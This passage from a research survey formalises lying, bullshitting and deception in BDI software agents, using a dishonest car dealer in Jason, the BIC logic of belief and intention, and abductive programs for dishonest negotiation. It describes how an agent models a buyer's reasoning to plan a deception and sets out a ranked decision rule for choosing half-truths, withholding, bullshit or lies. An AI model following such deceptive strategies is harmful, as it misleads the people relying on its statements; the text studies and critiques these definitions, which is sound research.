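The agents fill in these predicates as they exchange messages:

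- After a tell, the receiver adds the content to its belief base, with the sender as source, and also records that the sender believes it. The sender records that the receiver now believes it.
- After an ask, the receiver records that the sender desires the content.
- After a response, both agents update as they do after a tell. The agent that asked adds the answer and attributes it to the agent that gave it, which in turn records that its answer has been believed.

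Jason's documentation was ambiguous about whether a tell conveys ψ or only that the sender believes ψ. In these updates the receiver comes to believe both. After a lie about the car, the buyer therefore believes ψ and believes that the dealer believes ψ, and the dealer would reject both beliefs.

The updates don't tell the dealer what the buyer will conclude. In the modal logics that philosophers usually use for belief, an agent that believes ψ and believes that ψ implies φ automatically believes φ. Jason has no such principle for a predicate called `believes`, so the programmer has to supply the inference. Panisson and colleagues do this with two rules by which the dealer simulates the buyer's reasoning. The code below does the same job in a simplified form. It starts from a fact recording what the buyer has said about its criteria for a car:

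```
criterion(buyer, both(safe(C),fast(C)), buy(C)).

believes(A,Q) :- criterion(A,P,Q) & accepts(A,P).
accepts(A,both(P1,P2)) :- believes(A,P1) & believes(A,P2).
```

The rule for `accepts` checks whether the other agent believes both conditions of a criterion. If it does, the rule for `believes` attributes the conclusion to that agent as well. In the logical notation, the dealer reasons as follows:

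$$
\frac{B_d\big(B_b(\psi_1 \land \psi_2 \rightarrow \varphi)\big) \qquad B_d\big(B_b(\psi_1)\big) \qquad B_d\big(B_b(\psi_2)\big)}{B_d\big(B_b(\varphi)\big)}
$$

Every formula in this inference is about the buyer's beliefs. The dealer doesn't have to believe ψ₁, ψ₂ or φ, or think the buyer's criterion is sensible.

### Selling the Renault

The dealer in the example believes that the Renault is not safe, and has no information on whether it is fast:

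```
~safe(renault).
```

The buyer tells the dealer that cars that are safe and fast are worth buying, then asks whether the Renault is safe and whether it is fast. The dealer answers yes to both.

| Message | What the dealer records | What the buyer records |
|---|---|---|
| buyer tells: safe and fast cars are worth buying | the buyer believes this | the dealer now believes this |
| buyer asks: `safe(renault)` | `desires(buyer,safe(renault))` | |
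| dealer responds: `safe(renault)` | `believes(buyer,safe(renault))` | `safe(renault)[source(dealer)]` and `believes(dealer,safe(renault))` |
| buyer asks: `fast(renault)` | `desires(buyer,fast(renault))` | |
| dealer responds: `fast(renault)` | `believes(buyer,fast(renault))` | `fast(renault)[source(dealer)]` and `believes(dealer,fast(renault))` |

The answer about safety is a lie because the dealer's belief base contains `~safe(renault)`. The answer about speed is bullshit because the dealer can derive neither `fast(renault)` nor `~fast(renault)`. The buyer asks the questions one at a time here, but asking both at once would make no difference.

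After the last response, the dealer can query its own belief base for `believes(buyer,buy(renault))`. It finds the buyer's criterion, substitutes the Renault for the variable, and checks the two conditions. It has just recorded that the buyer believes the Renault is safe and fast, so the query succeeds, and the dealer now believes that the buyer considers the Renault worth buying. No message has contained `buy(renault)`, and the dealer hasn't had to recommend the car.

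The dealer needed both dishonest answers to expect a sale. If it had lied about safety but admitted that it knew nothing about the car's speed, it could not have derived `believes(buyer,fast(renault))`, and the query would have failed. It would also have failed if the dealer had bullshitted about speed but told the truth about safety. An honest dealer would have answered "no" and "I don't know", and would have had no reason under the rules to expect a sale.

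None of this depends on whether the Renault is actually safe and fast. If it is both, the dealer still lied to the buyer, even though the car it sold meets the buyer's criteria.

### The deception in the example

The buyer's conclusion that the Renault is worth buying may not fit the definition of deception, which requires the dealer to believe the conclusion is false. It seems an obvious candidate because the dealer wants a sale, has a model of how the buyer decides, and has given the buyer the two premises needed to reach that conclusion.

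The dealer believes that the Renault is unsafe. The buyer has said that a car is worth buying if it is safe and fast, which is not the same as saying that an unsafe car is never worth buying. An unsafe car might be cheap enough to be worth buying for spare parts. From `~safe(renault)` and the buyer's criterion alone, the dealer can't derive `~buy(renault)`, so it would have no view on whether the Renault is worth buying. To make the conclusion one that the dealer believes false, we would need to add something like

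```
~buy(C) :- ~safe(C).
```

This may well be the intended reading of the example, since in ordinary conversation someone who says that safe and fast cars are worth buying usually implies that other cars aren't. A Jason interpreter doesn't make this inference by itself.

Even without the extra rule, the dealer deceives the buyer about the car's safety if it wants the buyer to believe the answer. In that case, ψ and φ are the same proposition, and the deception is a successful lie. The answer about speed is harder to classify because the dealer wants the buyer to believe that the car is fast but doesn't believe this to be false. This bullshit therefore doesn't count as deception about speed, and it contributes to a deception only if the dealer believes that the final conclusion is false.

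The definition also includes what the dealer is trying to achieve. Sarkadi and colleagues made this more explicit a year later by requiring the deceiver to have an ulterior goal or desire, which in the car example is presumably the sale. A 2020 summary in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* has nearly the same definition, for a Deceiver and an Interrogator that play dialogue games.

The two inference rules let the dealer work out what the buyer believes after the dealer has answered, but they don't establish that the dealer has such a goal. A dealer that always says yes could run the same query afterwards and discover only then that the buyer wants the car. To plan a deception, an agent has to suppose, before answering, that it gives a certain answer, derive what the buyer would conclude, and choose the answer because of that conclusion. A programmer could write this into the dealer's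 plans, for instance by having the dealer add the hypothetical answers to its model of the buyer before it sends anything. The goal would then be visible in the code, which would make it easier to distinguish a deceptive dealer from a careless one.

### A very trusting buyer

The buyer accepts every answer without asking where the dealer got its information or considering that a dealer profits from saying that its cars are safe. Because Jason labels beliefs with their sources, a more careful buyer's rule for deciding what to buy could require someone other than the dealer to confirm that the car is safe. The dealer's two answers alone would then not produce `buy(renault)`.

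The dealer's updates also rely on the buyer's trust. As soon as the dealer answers, it records that the buyer believes the answer. With a buyer that checks sources, this record would be wrong, and the dealer would conclude that it had made a sale when it hadn't. The dealer also accepts the buyer's stated criterion without question, although the buyer could have lied about what it is looking for or left something out. If the buyer secretly required a low price as well, the dealer could again wrongly conclude that it had made a sale.

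A cautious buyer can defend itself by not revealing how it will decide. The dealer can predict the buyer's conclusion only because the buyer announced its criterion. If the buyer had asked about safety, speed, colour and the number of doors without saying which of them mattered, the dealer could still have lied about all four, but it would have had no basis for inferring a purchase. Human buyers reveal similar information when they tell a salesman what would persuade them to sign today.

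### Wanting to know and wanting it to be true

When the buyer asks whether the Renault is safe, the dealer records `desires(buyer,safe(renault))`. Read literally, this means the buyer wants the Renault to be safe, but the question only shows that the buyer wants to know whether it is.

With this particular question the confusion is harmless, because people who ask whether a car is safe usually hope that it is. But suppose the buyer asks whether the Renault has been in a crash. The dealer would record

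```
desires(buyer,crashed(renault)).
```

A dealer that used this record to please the buyer would try to offer it a wreck. The record also doesn't distinguish questions from requests. A buyer that asks whether the tyres are new and one that asks the dealer to fit new tyres would both appear as `desires(buyer,new_tyres(renault))`.

The problem is in the representation and has a simple remedy. *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication*, a follow-up by the same group from December 2018, distinguishes the two cases. An agent that receives an achieve message infers that the sender desires φ, while an agent that receives an AskIf infers that the sender desires to know φ. In the paper's example, a professor asks his students whether they like paper seminars, and they infer that he wants to know who likes them, which doesn't imply that he wants any of them to.

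### One level of theory of mind

The dealer has beliefs about the buyer's beliefs, but the account of the sale doesn't go any deeper. This is first-order theory of mind. At the next level, the dealer would also have beliefs about what the buyer believes about the dealer:

```
believes(buyer,believes(dealer,safe(renault))).
```

The buyer does acquire the belief inside this expression, because it records that the dealer believes its own answer, but the dealer doesn't keep track of this.

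A liar often has good reason to represent what others believe about its own beliefs. If the buyer has seen the dealer reading a crash report on the Renault, the buyer will know that the dealer believes the car is unsafe, and a simple "yes" when asked whether it is safe will only make the buyer suspicious. A first-order dealer cannot represent what the buyer believes about the dealer's beliefs, so it would lie anyway, without foreseeing that the lie will fail.

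The same limit affects whether the dealer asserts anything at all. Bach and Harnish's definition of assertion requires an intention about what the hearer will think the speaker believes. A dealer whose theory of mind stops at the first level can't represent such an intention, so its "yes" would not be an assertion by their definition, and on a strict reading the dealer wouldn't be lying either. Panisson and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the acts in terms of tell messages, for which Jason requires no such intention.

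The car sale shows that the definitions can run in an agent language. It has one dealer with one relevant belief and one buyer that trusts the dealer completely, so the rules determine the outcome. It provides no evidence about how often such a dealer would succeed against different buyers, or whether a dealer that can deceive would outsell one that only lies. Still, writing the definitions as a program forces the programmer to make decisions that an informal account can leave vague, such as which negation to use and what an agent should record when another agent asks it a question.

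### Later work on the same representation

No later program for BDI agents appears to have gone much further in treating lying, bullshitting and deceiving together. Most work since then in Jason and related languages has developed the theory of mind that deception depends on.

The follow-up from December 2018 set out the updates as an operational semantics, in the same style as the rules for sending a tell. It also addressed the assumption that agents accept everything they are told. Before the sender of a tell records that the receiver believes φ, it applies a function that uses what the sender knows about the receiver to predict whether the receiver will believe φ. The receiver has a corresponding function for predicting whether the sender believes φ. The programmer has to supply both functions. Each prediction can carry a label γ for its certainty, but the worked examples leave γ out.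 Sarkadi and colleagues followed in 2019 with an implementation in which the hearer may distrust the speaker.

The main result of *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* is that agents need fewer messages to reach a shared belief if they have a theory of mind. An agent considers a belief φ shared with another agent if it believes φ and believes that the other does too. Without a theory of mind, agents need at least two messages to reach this state, since each has to hear φ from the other. With one, a single tell message is enough, because the sender already believes φ and now records that the receiver does too. The proof assumes that the agents cooperate and trust each other, and that no messages get lost.

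Under this definition, the buyer and the lying car dealer disagree about whether they share a belief. The buyer believes that the Renault is safe and that the dealer believes so too, so from its point of view the belief is shared. The dealer believes that the Renault is unsafe and knows that it has persuaded the buyer otherwise, so from its point of view nothing is shared. If the buyer then made joint plans with the dealer, it would be relying on an agreement that exists only in its own belief base.

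In 2024 da Silva, Rocha and colleagues, in *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, implemented degrees of certainty in JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with tools for programming environments and organisations. An agent that receives a tell records that the sender believes the content, with a certainty γ, because people are not always honest. When several agents have reported on the same matter, the receiver combines their reports. With $n^+$ agents that believe φ and $n^-$ that don't, the combined certainty is

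$$\gamma = \delta + (1-\delta)\,\kappa\,\frac{n^+ - n^-}{n^+ + n^-},$$

where δ is the sum of the supporters' certainties divided by the total number of agents, and κ is a number that controls how much agreement counts.

They applied this to detecting stress among colleagues, each of whom talks to a personal agent through a chatbot. Suppose two colleagues say Jane is stressed, each with certainty 0.8, and κ is 0.5. The combined certainty is 0.9. If a third colleague says she isn't, it falls to about 0.61. A colleague who lies about Jane has the same effect as one who honestly disagrees, because the formula uses what people report, not their motives. But a single lie doesn't decide the outcome here, as it did for the car buyer.

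da Silva and colleagues also added a message type, `share_tom`, with which an agent can pass on its beliefs about what a third agent believes. This would create new opportunities for dishonesty, although their system doesn't explore them. A rival dealer could tell the buyer that the insurer believes the Renault to be unsafe. If the rival believes that the insurer thinks the opposite, this is a lie about the insurer, even if the rival has no opinion about the car.

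*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) returns to lies, bullshit and deception together, but studies how they evolve in societies of agents rather than how to program a single dishonest agent.

### BDI agents that speak through language models

Other researchers have connected BDI agents to large language models so that people can talk to the agents in ordinary sentences. In *ChatBDI*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) call the BDI agent an "intentional brain" and the language model a "language actuator". The agent supplies the intentions, which in their view language models lack, and the model supplies fluent wording. A programmer can add ChatBDI to an existing agent without changing its source code. Their longer paper, *Let Me Talk to You!*, presents the framework for agents written in Jason. *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026) describes VEsNA, a Jason extension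 whose agents have bodies in three-dimensional worlds, talk to people through ChatBDI, and act according to a simulated personality and mood.

These systems are built for conversation, and their designers don't present them as models of dishonesty. But they raise a question for the definitions of Panisson and colleagues, because the agent's message is no longer the sentence the buyer reads. Suppose an honest dealer believes `inspected(c7)` and sends this as the content of a tell. The language model might turn it into "This car has been inspected and is in excellent condition." The agent has said only what it believes, but the buyer also reads that the car is in excellent condition, about which the agent may have no belief.

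The agent was sincere if we judge it by its tell message, but if we judge the whole system by the sentence, part of what it said meets the definition of bullshit. The sentence seems the better choice when the hearer is a person, who never sees the tell message. But checking the sentence would require translating it back into propositions and comparing each one with the belief base.

Translation in the other direction can cause errors too. If a buyer says, "I'd want to be sure it's safe," the system must classify this as either a question about the car or a statement of the buyer's criteria. A mistake would put a false entry in the dealer's model of the buyer, and the dealer would then use that entry to simulate the buyer's reasoning. In the stress-detection system, da Silva and colleagues allow for such mistakes by letting γ include the chatbot's certainty that it has understood the user.

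NatBDI goes further and expresses the agent's beliefs and plans in natural language. According to the survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), it selects a plan by using a natural language inference model to determine whether the agent's beliefs entail the plan's context. Such models typically classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, which correspond to believing ψ, believing ¬ψ and being ignorant about ψ. The distinction between lying and bullshitting could therefore be carried over. But whether an answer was a lie would then depend on a trained model's classification, which can be wrong, whereas in Jason it depends on whether the interpreter can derive `~safe(renault)`.

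## Lies and bullshit in a logic of belief, intention and communication

The Jason definitions classify a message by querying one dealer's belief base. A logic of belief can be used to prove claims about all speakers, for instance that nobody can lie and bullshit with the same statement. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig built such a logic, called BIC, from operators for belief, intention and communication. Caminada had earlier defined both acts using knowledge instead of belief, a difference that matters whenever a speaker is mistaken.

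### Definitions that use knowledge

Caminada wrote his two definitions from 2009 with an operator $K_a$ for what agent $a$ knows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lie:}\quad & \mathit{utters}_a(\psi) \land K_a(\neg\psi)\\
\text{bullshit:}\quad & \mathit{utters}_a(\psi) \land \neg K_a(\psi) \land \neg K_a(\neg\psi)
\end{aligned}
$$

*Truth, Lies and BS*, Caminada's short version of the same paper, specifies that $K$ follows S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which agents know only true propositions. Suppose a faulty record has convinced the dealer that a car has crashed, but the dealer tells the buyer it is clean. If the car really is clean, the dealer doesn't know that it crashed, so the statement isn't a lie. The dealer doesn't know that the car is clean either, so the statement counts as bullshit. An honest mistake also counts as bullshit, because a dealer that sincerely calls a crashed car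 clean based on its records knows neither that the car is clean nor that it isn't.

S5 handles such mistakes badly in any case. In S5, an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. The mistaken dealer would therefore know that it didn't know the car's history, and could hardly be convinced of anything about it.

Later in the paper, Caminada proposes a weaker notion of knowledge, on which an agent knows ψ if it has an argument for ψ that it can defend against criticism. In his example, Alex and Bob both think a bank is close to bankruptcy because it invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities. Bob has also read that the finance minister promised to rescue the bank, and he knows that the state can't afford to. If both say that the bank is about to fail, Alex's claim is more bullshit than Bob's, because Alex couldn't answer someone who brought up the minister's promise. If Bob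 said the bank was fine, he would be lying, since his own arguments support the opposite.

This makes bullshit a matter of degree. It also means that Charles counts as more knowledgeable than Alex, a result that Caminada himself calls controversial. Charles has heard about the promise but not about the state's finances, so he wrongly expects the bank to survive, while Alex is right.

BIC keeps a sharp distinction between bullshit and sincerity but replaces knowledge with belief, which can be false. Heidenreich writes Caminada's formulas with a belief operator too, which makes Caminada's account look more similar to BIC than it is.

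### Operators and possible worlds

Sakama and colleagues published a preliminary version of their account in 2010. It adds $C_{ab}(\psi)$ to the operators $B_a$ and $I_a$. $C_{ab}(\psi)$ means that $a$ communicates $\psi$ to $b$ in any form, including a nod.

The meaning of these operators comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each agent and each world, a model specifies which worlds are compatible with what the agent believes there. The agent believes ψ if ψ is true in all of them. Take the dealer from the Jason example, who believes that the Renault is unsafe and has no idea whether it is fast. Two kinds of world are compatible with its beliefs:

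| | Safe? | Fast? |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | no | yes |
| World 2 | no | no |

The Renault is unsafe in both worlds, so the dealer believes that it is unsafe. It is fast in one and slow in the other, so the dealer has no belief about whether it is fast. If we added a third world in which the Renault is safe, the dealer would no longer have a belief about whether it is safe, and answering "yes" to the buyer's question would be bullshit instead of a lie.

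Intention and communication work in the same way, each with its own set of compatible worlds. The following axioms do most of the work in the proofs:

| Principle | In symbols | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $B_a(\psi) \land B_a(\psi \rightarrow \varphi) \rightarrow B_a(\varphi)$ | $B$, $I$ and $C$ |
| Consistency | $\neg(B_a(\psi) \land B_a(\neg\psi))$ | $B$, $I$ and $C$ |
| Awareness of an attitude or act | $B_a(\psi) \rightarrow B_a(B_a(\psi))$ | an agent's own $B$, $I$ and $C$ |
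| Awareness of its absence | $\neg B_a(\psi) \rightarrow B_a(\neg B_a(\psi))$ | an agent's own $B$, $I$ and $C$ |

The last two rows mean that agents are never wrong about whether they believe, intend or communicate something. Every agent also believes, intends and communicates every theorem of the logic. For example, each agent always tells every other agent that the Renault is either safe or not safe. Sakama and colleagues accept this consequence because they need the rule to make the axioms match the models.

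Two further axioms connect communication to intention. Under the first, an agent intends to communicate whatever it communicates, which rules out slips of the tongue. Under the second, an agent intends not to communicate whatever it doesn't communicate. This is much harder to accept, because it means that a dealer who forgets to mention the tyres intended not to mention them.

BIC has no axiom connecting what an agent communicates with whether it believes it, so, unlike the FIPA standard, it allows agents to lie. It also has no axiom connecting what $a$ communicates with what $b$ then believes. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) presents a logic that models how a lie or a bluff changes the hearer's information. In one version, hearers ignore a lie that contradicts what they already believe, and in another, they accept it and revise their beliefs to stay consistent.

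### The definitions

With these operators, Sakama and colleagues define the following acts by a speaker $a$ towards a hearer $b$:

| Act | Definition |
|---|---|
| sincere communication | $C_{ab}(\psi) \land B_a(\psi)$ |
| intentional sincere communication | $C_{ab}(\psi) \land B_a(\psi) \land I_a(B_b(\psi))$ |
| lie | $C_{ab}(\psi) \land B_a(\neg\psi) \land I_a(B_b(\psi))$ |
| bullshit | $C_{ab}(\psi) \land \neg B_a(\psi) \land \neg B_a(\neg\psi)$ |
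| intentional bullshit | $C_{ab}(\psi) \land \neg B_a(\psi) \land \neg B_a(\neg\psi) \land I_a(B_b(\psi))$ |

The definition of bullshit is the one from the Jason example, but a liar must now also intend the hearer to believe the statement. (A variant covers liars who want to mislead the hearer only about what they themselves believe.)

Bullshit is "intentional" when the speaker intends the hearer to believe ψ. Other bullshit can still be deliberate. A salesman on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about wants the customer to believe him, so his bullshit is intentional. A financial consultant paid by the hour may recommend shares without knowing whether they are a good investment. He doesn't mind whether the client ends up favouring shares or bonds, as long as the client thinks the advice rests on expertise.

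Under these definitions, the dealer that calls a crashed car clean is sincere because it believes what it says. The dealer that calls a clean car clean while believing it has crashed is lying, provided it wants the buyer to believe the statement.

The axioms also explain part of Moore's paradox. A dealer cannot sincerely communicate "the car is clean, but I don't believe it is". To be sincere, it would have to believe both halves, $B_d(\psi)$ and $B_d(\neg B_d(\psi))$. Because the dealer is aware of its own beliefs, the first half implies $B_d(B_d(\psi))$, so it would believe both that it believes ψ and that it doesn't. The dealer can still use the sentence to lie, for example, if it believes the car has crashed but wants the buyer to think that the car is clean and the dealer is merely pessimistic.

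Unlike Jason, BIC needs no special rule for a false "I don't know", because its agents are always aware of their own beliefs. For the same reason, they cannot bullshit about what they believe.

### Every intentional statement falls under one of three headings

Suppose $a$ communicates ψ to $b$, intending $b$ to believe it. Sakama and colleagues prove that $a$ is then either sincere, lying or bullshitting:

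$$C_{ab}(\psi) \land I_a(B_b(\psi)) \;\equiv\; \text{I-SINC}_{ab}(\psi) \lor \text{LIE}_{ab}(\psi) \lor \text{I-BS}_{ab}(\psi)$$

The right-hand side lists intentional sincere communication, lying and intentional bullshit. The proof from left to right divides the possible cases twice:

1. Either $B_a(\psi)$ or $\neg B_a(\psi)$. If $B_a(\psi)$, the speaker meets the definition of intentional sincere communication.
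2. If $\neg B_a(\psi)$, then either $B_a(\neg\psi)$ or $\neg B_a(\neg\psi)$. If $B_a(\neg\psi)$, the speaker is lying.
3. If $\neg B_a(\neg\psi)$, the speaker has no belief either way, and this is intentional bullshit.

From right to left the proof is immediate, because all three definitions contain both $C_{ab}(\psi)$ and $I_a(B_b(\psi))$.

None of these steps uses an axiom about belief, so the three headings would cover every case even if agents had contradictory beliefs. Consistency keeps the headings from overlapping, since an agent that believed both ψ and ¬ψ would be sincere and lying at the same time.

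The theorem applies only if the speaker wants the hearer to believe the statement. Someone who says something obviously false as a joke is not being sincere, lying or bullshitting by these definitions. Sincerity in BIC also requires less than honesty does in everyday speech. The dealer who truthfully mentions last month's inspection to hide a crash is sincere in BIC, even though this half-truth is meant to make the buyer infer something the dealer believes is false.

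### "The Renault is safe and fast"

The dealer in the Jason example lied about the Renault's safety and bullshitted about its speed. Suppose it puts both claims into one sentence. Let $s$ mean that the Renault is safe and $f$ that it is fast, and suppose the dealer $d$ wants the buyer $b$ to believe both. In BIC the whole sentence is a lie:

1. From $C_{db}(s)$ and $C_{db}(f)$ we get $C_{db}(s \land f)$, because an agent that communicates two things communicates their conjunction.
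2. From $B_d(\neg s)$ we get $B_d(\neg(s \land f))$. If the Renault isn't safe, it isn't both safe and fast, and beliefs in BIC include their logical consequences.
3. From $I_d(B_b(s))$ and $I_d(B_b(f))$ we get $I_d(B_b(s \land f))$.

These are the three parts of the definition of a lie. Sakama and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a lie joined to a sincere statement and for two lies. The same proof works for bullshit because it doesn't depend on what the dealer believes about $f$.

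We can work out the remaining combinations in the same way, again assuming that the speaker wants the hearer to believe both parts:

| First part | Second part | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| sincere | sincere | sincere |
| sincere | bullshit | bullshit |
| bullshit | bullshit | bullshit or a lie |
| lie | anything | lie |

The second row holds because a dealer that believed $s$ and disbelieved "$s$ and $f$" would have to disbelieve $f$, and a dealer bullshitting about $f$ doesn't. The third row is the odd one. Suppose a mechanic has told the dealer that the Renault can't be both safe and fast, without saying which quality it lacks. "It's safe" and "it's fast" are then each bullshit, but "it's safe and fast" is a lie.

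Whether a conjunction is a lie also depends on the speaker's intention. If the dealer wants the buyer to believe that the Renault is safe but doesn't care what the buyer thinks about its speed, the dealer does not intend the buyer to believe the conjunction. It is still lying about safety, but the conjunction as a whole is not a lie.

The converse of the rule doesn't hold, since a lie about a conjunction need not contain a lie about each part. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who claims skill in typing and technical writing but has no skill in technical writing. The whole claim is a lie even if the applicant types well.

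### From BIC to a Jason belief base

The belief conditions translate directly into queries. After the dealer has sent a `tell` with the content `safe(renault)`, an auditor can run these three on its belief base:

| Query that succeeds | BIC condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `safe(renault)` | $B_d(s)$ | sincere |
| `~safe(renault)` | $B_d(\neg s)$ | lie |
| `not safe(renault) & not ~safe(renault)` | $\neg B_d(s) \land \neg B_d(\neg s)$ | bullshit |

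The auditor can get $C_{db}(s)$ from a record of sent messages, but has to assume $I_d(B_b(s))$ or look for it in the dealer's plans, because the belief base lists only the dealer's beliefs. If the assumption is right, the exhaustiveness theorem guarantees a verdict for every message.

If the dealer has stored contradictory reports about the Renault, the first two queries both succeed, so they don't give a single verdict. BIC's axioms exclude such contradictions, so it doesn't specify which verdict should take precedence. A reasonable auditor would check the source annotations. If the dealer's own inspection found the car unsafe, and the only support for `safe(renault)` is a remark by the previous owner, "lie" is probably the better description. That judgment requires a policy about which sources count, which the definitions don't provide.

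Contradictory beliefs cause fewer problems in Jason than they would in BIC without the consistency axiom. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a dealer with contradictory beliefs about the Renault would also believe that every car on the lot is both clean and crashed. In Jason, the dealer would just have two conflicting beliefs about the Renault.

The second mismatch is that a Jason agent believes only what it stores or can derive by its rules. Suppose the dealer holds `~safe(renault)` and sends the whole sentence as a single term:

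```
.send(buyer,tell,both(safe(renault),fast(renault)))
```

As long as no rule mentions `both`, the interpreter can derive neither this term nor its strong negation. The auditor's queries therefore return "bullshit", although the sentence is a lie in BIC. The programmer can fix this case with two rules:

```
~both(safe(C),fast(C)) :- ~safe(C).
~both(safe(C),fast(C)) :- ~fast(C).
```

Other inferences need other rules, and no finite list of rules would reproduce all of logic. An auditor could instead judge each claim in the sentence separately, which would give the buyer more information than a single verdict. But judging them separately would miss a dealer who bullshits about both claims while believing that they can't both be true.

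BIC doesn't always classify statements better than Jason. Imagine that the dealer has hundreds of service records for a car, and that comparing them all would prove that somebody had wound back the odometer, but nobody has done so. By the closure axiom, the dealer believes that the odometer reading is false, so it is lying if it assures a buyer that the reading is genuine. That seems unfair, since the dealer hasn't noticed anything wrong. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, known as logical omniscience, as an important limitation of their approach. In Jason, the assurance would count as bullshit if the dealer had no belief about whether the reading was genuine, which is closer to what most people would say.

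The BIC verdict is more plausible for short, obvious inferences, and the Jason verdict is more plausible for long ones. The programmer's choice of rules determines which inferences count as obvious.

### A ranking of dishonest acts

Sakama and colleagues also propose six maxims for dishonest agents. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. Liars violate the maxim against saying what they believe is false, and bullshitters violate the one against saying what they lack evidence for. Speakers who tell half-truths or withhold information violate the maxim of giving as much information as the conversation requires.

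Three of the maxims concern quantity. An agent should lie, bullshit and withhold information no more than is necessary to reach its objective. If "it's safe and fast" is enough to sell the Renault, the dealer shouldn't add that it had one careful owner. Smaller lies distort the hearer's beliefs less, and are easier to keep up and harder to detect. There is no such maxim for half-truths, because a longer half-truth gives the hearer more true information.

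The other three rank the acts. As a decision rule for an agent that wants a hearer to believe φ, they amount to this:

1. If a half-truth would work, tell it.
2. Otherwise, if withholding information would work, do that.
3. Otherwise, if bullshit would work, bullshit.
4. Lie only if nothing else would work.

The formal versions of the maxims don't express this rule. Let $L$ stand for the agent's telling a lie with the objective that $b$ believe φ, and $M$ for its bullshitting with the same objective. The maxim that prefers bullshit to lies becomes

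$$\big(B_a(L \rightarrow B_b(\varphi)) \land B_a(M \rightarrow B_b(\varphi))\big) \rightarrow \neg L.$$

The formula is supposed to mean that if the agent believes that lying and bullshitting would each work, it doesn't lie. But the definition of $L$ requires that the agent not believe that $b$ believes φ, since otherwise it would have no reason to lie. Suppose the agent lies. Agents in BIC are aware of their own acts and attitudes, so $B_a(L)$. Together with $B_a(L \rightarrow B_b(\varphi))$ this gives $B_a(B_b(\varphi))$, which contradicts this requirement. So the first half of the formula is enough to rule out the lie, whether or not bullshit would have worked.

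So the formula is a theorem of BIC, and an agent can't violate it. The same argument applies to the other maxims. The formalisation fails because BIC can't represent time. Before the lie, the agent doesn't believe that $b$ believes φ, but it expects $b$ to believe φ afterwards. The formula puts both into the same moment. The maxims make sense in words, and a logic with time or actions could state them properly.

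Even when stated in words, the ranking has awkward consequences. A speaker's beliefs determine whether saying "the Renault is safe" is a lie or bullshit, so a dealer that has already found the fault can't choose to bullshit about it. But a dealer that expects to be asked about safety can avoid inspecting the car, and its "yes" is then the lesser wrong under the ranking. The ranking therefore gives an ignorant dealer a reason not to look up the records before answering, which the FIPA standard gave it a reason to do.

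The categories also overlap. Anyone who lies that the Renault is safe also withholds the information that it isn't, and Sakama and colleagues prove that every lie and every half-truth involves withholding information in this way. An agent therefore can't avoid withholding information by telling a half-truth, so the ranking makes sense only as a comparison between half-truths and silence.

A bigger difficulty is that the ranking depends on the form of the act and ignores what the hearer ends up believing. Suppose the dealer could sell a car by bullshitting about its top speed, or by making a true remark that will lead the buyer to conclude that the brakes work, when the dealer believes they don't. The maxims recommend the true remark, although the bullshit might turn out to be true and, even if false, would be less likely to kill the buyer. Sakama and colleagues say that they compare the acts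 only as communication and leave open whether they are morally justified in a given context. Caminada had written in 2009 that bullshit is no less harmful than lies in distorting what people know.

The ranking is also meant to help hearers decide whom to trust. If agents follow the maxims, an agent caught telling a half-truth may still be unwilling to lie, whereas a liar is presumably willing to do all the milder things as well. The first inference is reasonable, but the second can fail because telling a half-truth requires a model of what the hearer will infer. The Jason dealer that says yes to every question lies regularly but has no such model, so it couldn't tell a half-truth on purpose.

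### Programs with a stock of usable falsehoods

BIC classifies dishonest acts but contains no procedure for choosing one. In *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, Sakama (2011) approached this choice with logic programs, which represent knowledge as facts and rules, much as a Jason belief base does. He distinguishes misleading another agent into a wrong conclusion from preventing it from finding a correct explanation. If the buyer notices fresh paint on one door, a dealer might hide the real reason by inventing an owner who disliked the old colour.

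Heidenreich gives a simplified version of Sakama's approach. An agent has a pair $\langle K, D\rangle$, where $K$ is what it knows and $D$ is a set of disinformation, that is, statements it could use although it doesn't believe them. Every statement in $D$ is either false according to $K$ or undecided by $K$. To argue for a conclusion that doesn't follow from $K$, or to block one that does, the agent reasons from an altered knowledge base

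$$(K \setminus J) \cup I,$$

where $J$ is the part of $K$ that it leaves out and $I$ is the part of $D$ that it adds. If $I$ contains at least one statement that $K$ shows to be false, the agent is lying. If $I$ contains only undecided statements, it is bullshitting. If $I$ is empty, it is withholding information.

For the Renault, $K$ contains the fact that the car isn't safe and the buyer's rule that safe and fast cars are worth buying. $D$ contains "safe" and "fast". The dealer wants to argue that the Renault is worth buying, which doesn't follow from $K$. The dealer leaves out the fact that the car is unsafe, adds both statements from $D$, and can then derive the conclusion. Since "safe" is false according to $K$, the dealer is lying, as in BIC.

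The two accounts differ on the dealer who believes that the Renault can't be both safe and fast but doesn't know which quality it lacks. The program version checks the added statements one at a time, and $K$ decides neither, so it classifies the pair as bullshit. In BIC, their conjunction is a lie.

*A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents* (Sakama, Son and Pontelli, 2011) applies the same idea to bargaining. It divides disinformation into lies and bullshit, and has the program rank honest reasoning first, then bullshit, then lies. In one of its small examples, an agent needs $q$ to hold, believes that $p$ is false and has no information about $q$. The agent could assert $p$ and derive $q$ with the help of another assumption, but that would be a lie, so the program selects the direct assertion of $q$, which is only bullshit.

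Their longer example is a negotiation over a digital camera. The seller first offers camera A, claiming good quality and a student discount. The quality claim is bullshit, because the seller doesn't know whether A is any good. The buyer isn't a student, so the seller offers camera B for cash and again claims good quality, which is a lie because it knows B isn't good. The buyer holds out for a lower price, and the seller agrees on condition that the buyer join its mailing list. The buyer accepts without wanting to join.

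They classify the buyer's acceptance as bullshit too, because its program contains no information about whether it will join. In BIC, the classification would depend on what the buyer communicated. If it said it intended to join, it would be lying, since agents in BIC always know their own intentions. The program has no entry for the buyer's intentions, so it can't represent the buyer's reluctance.

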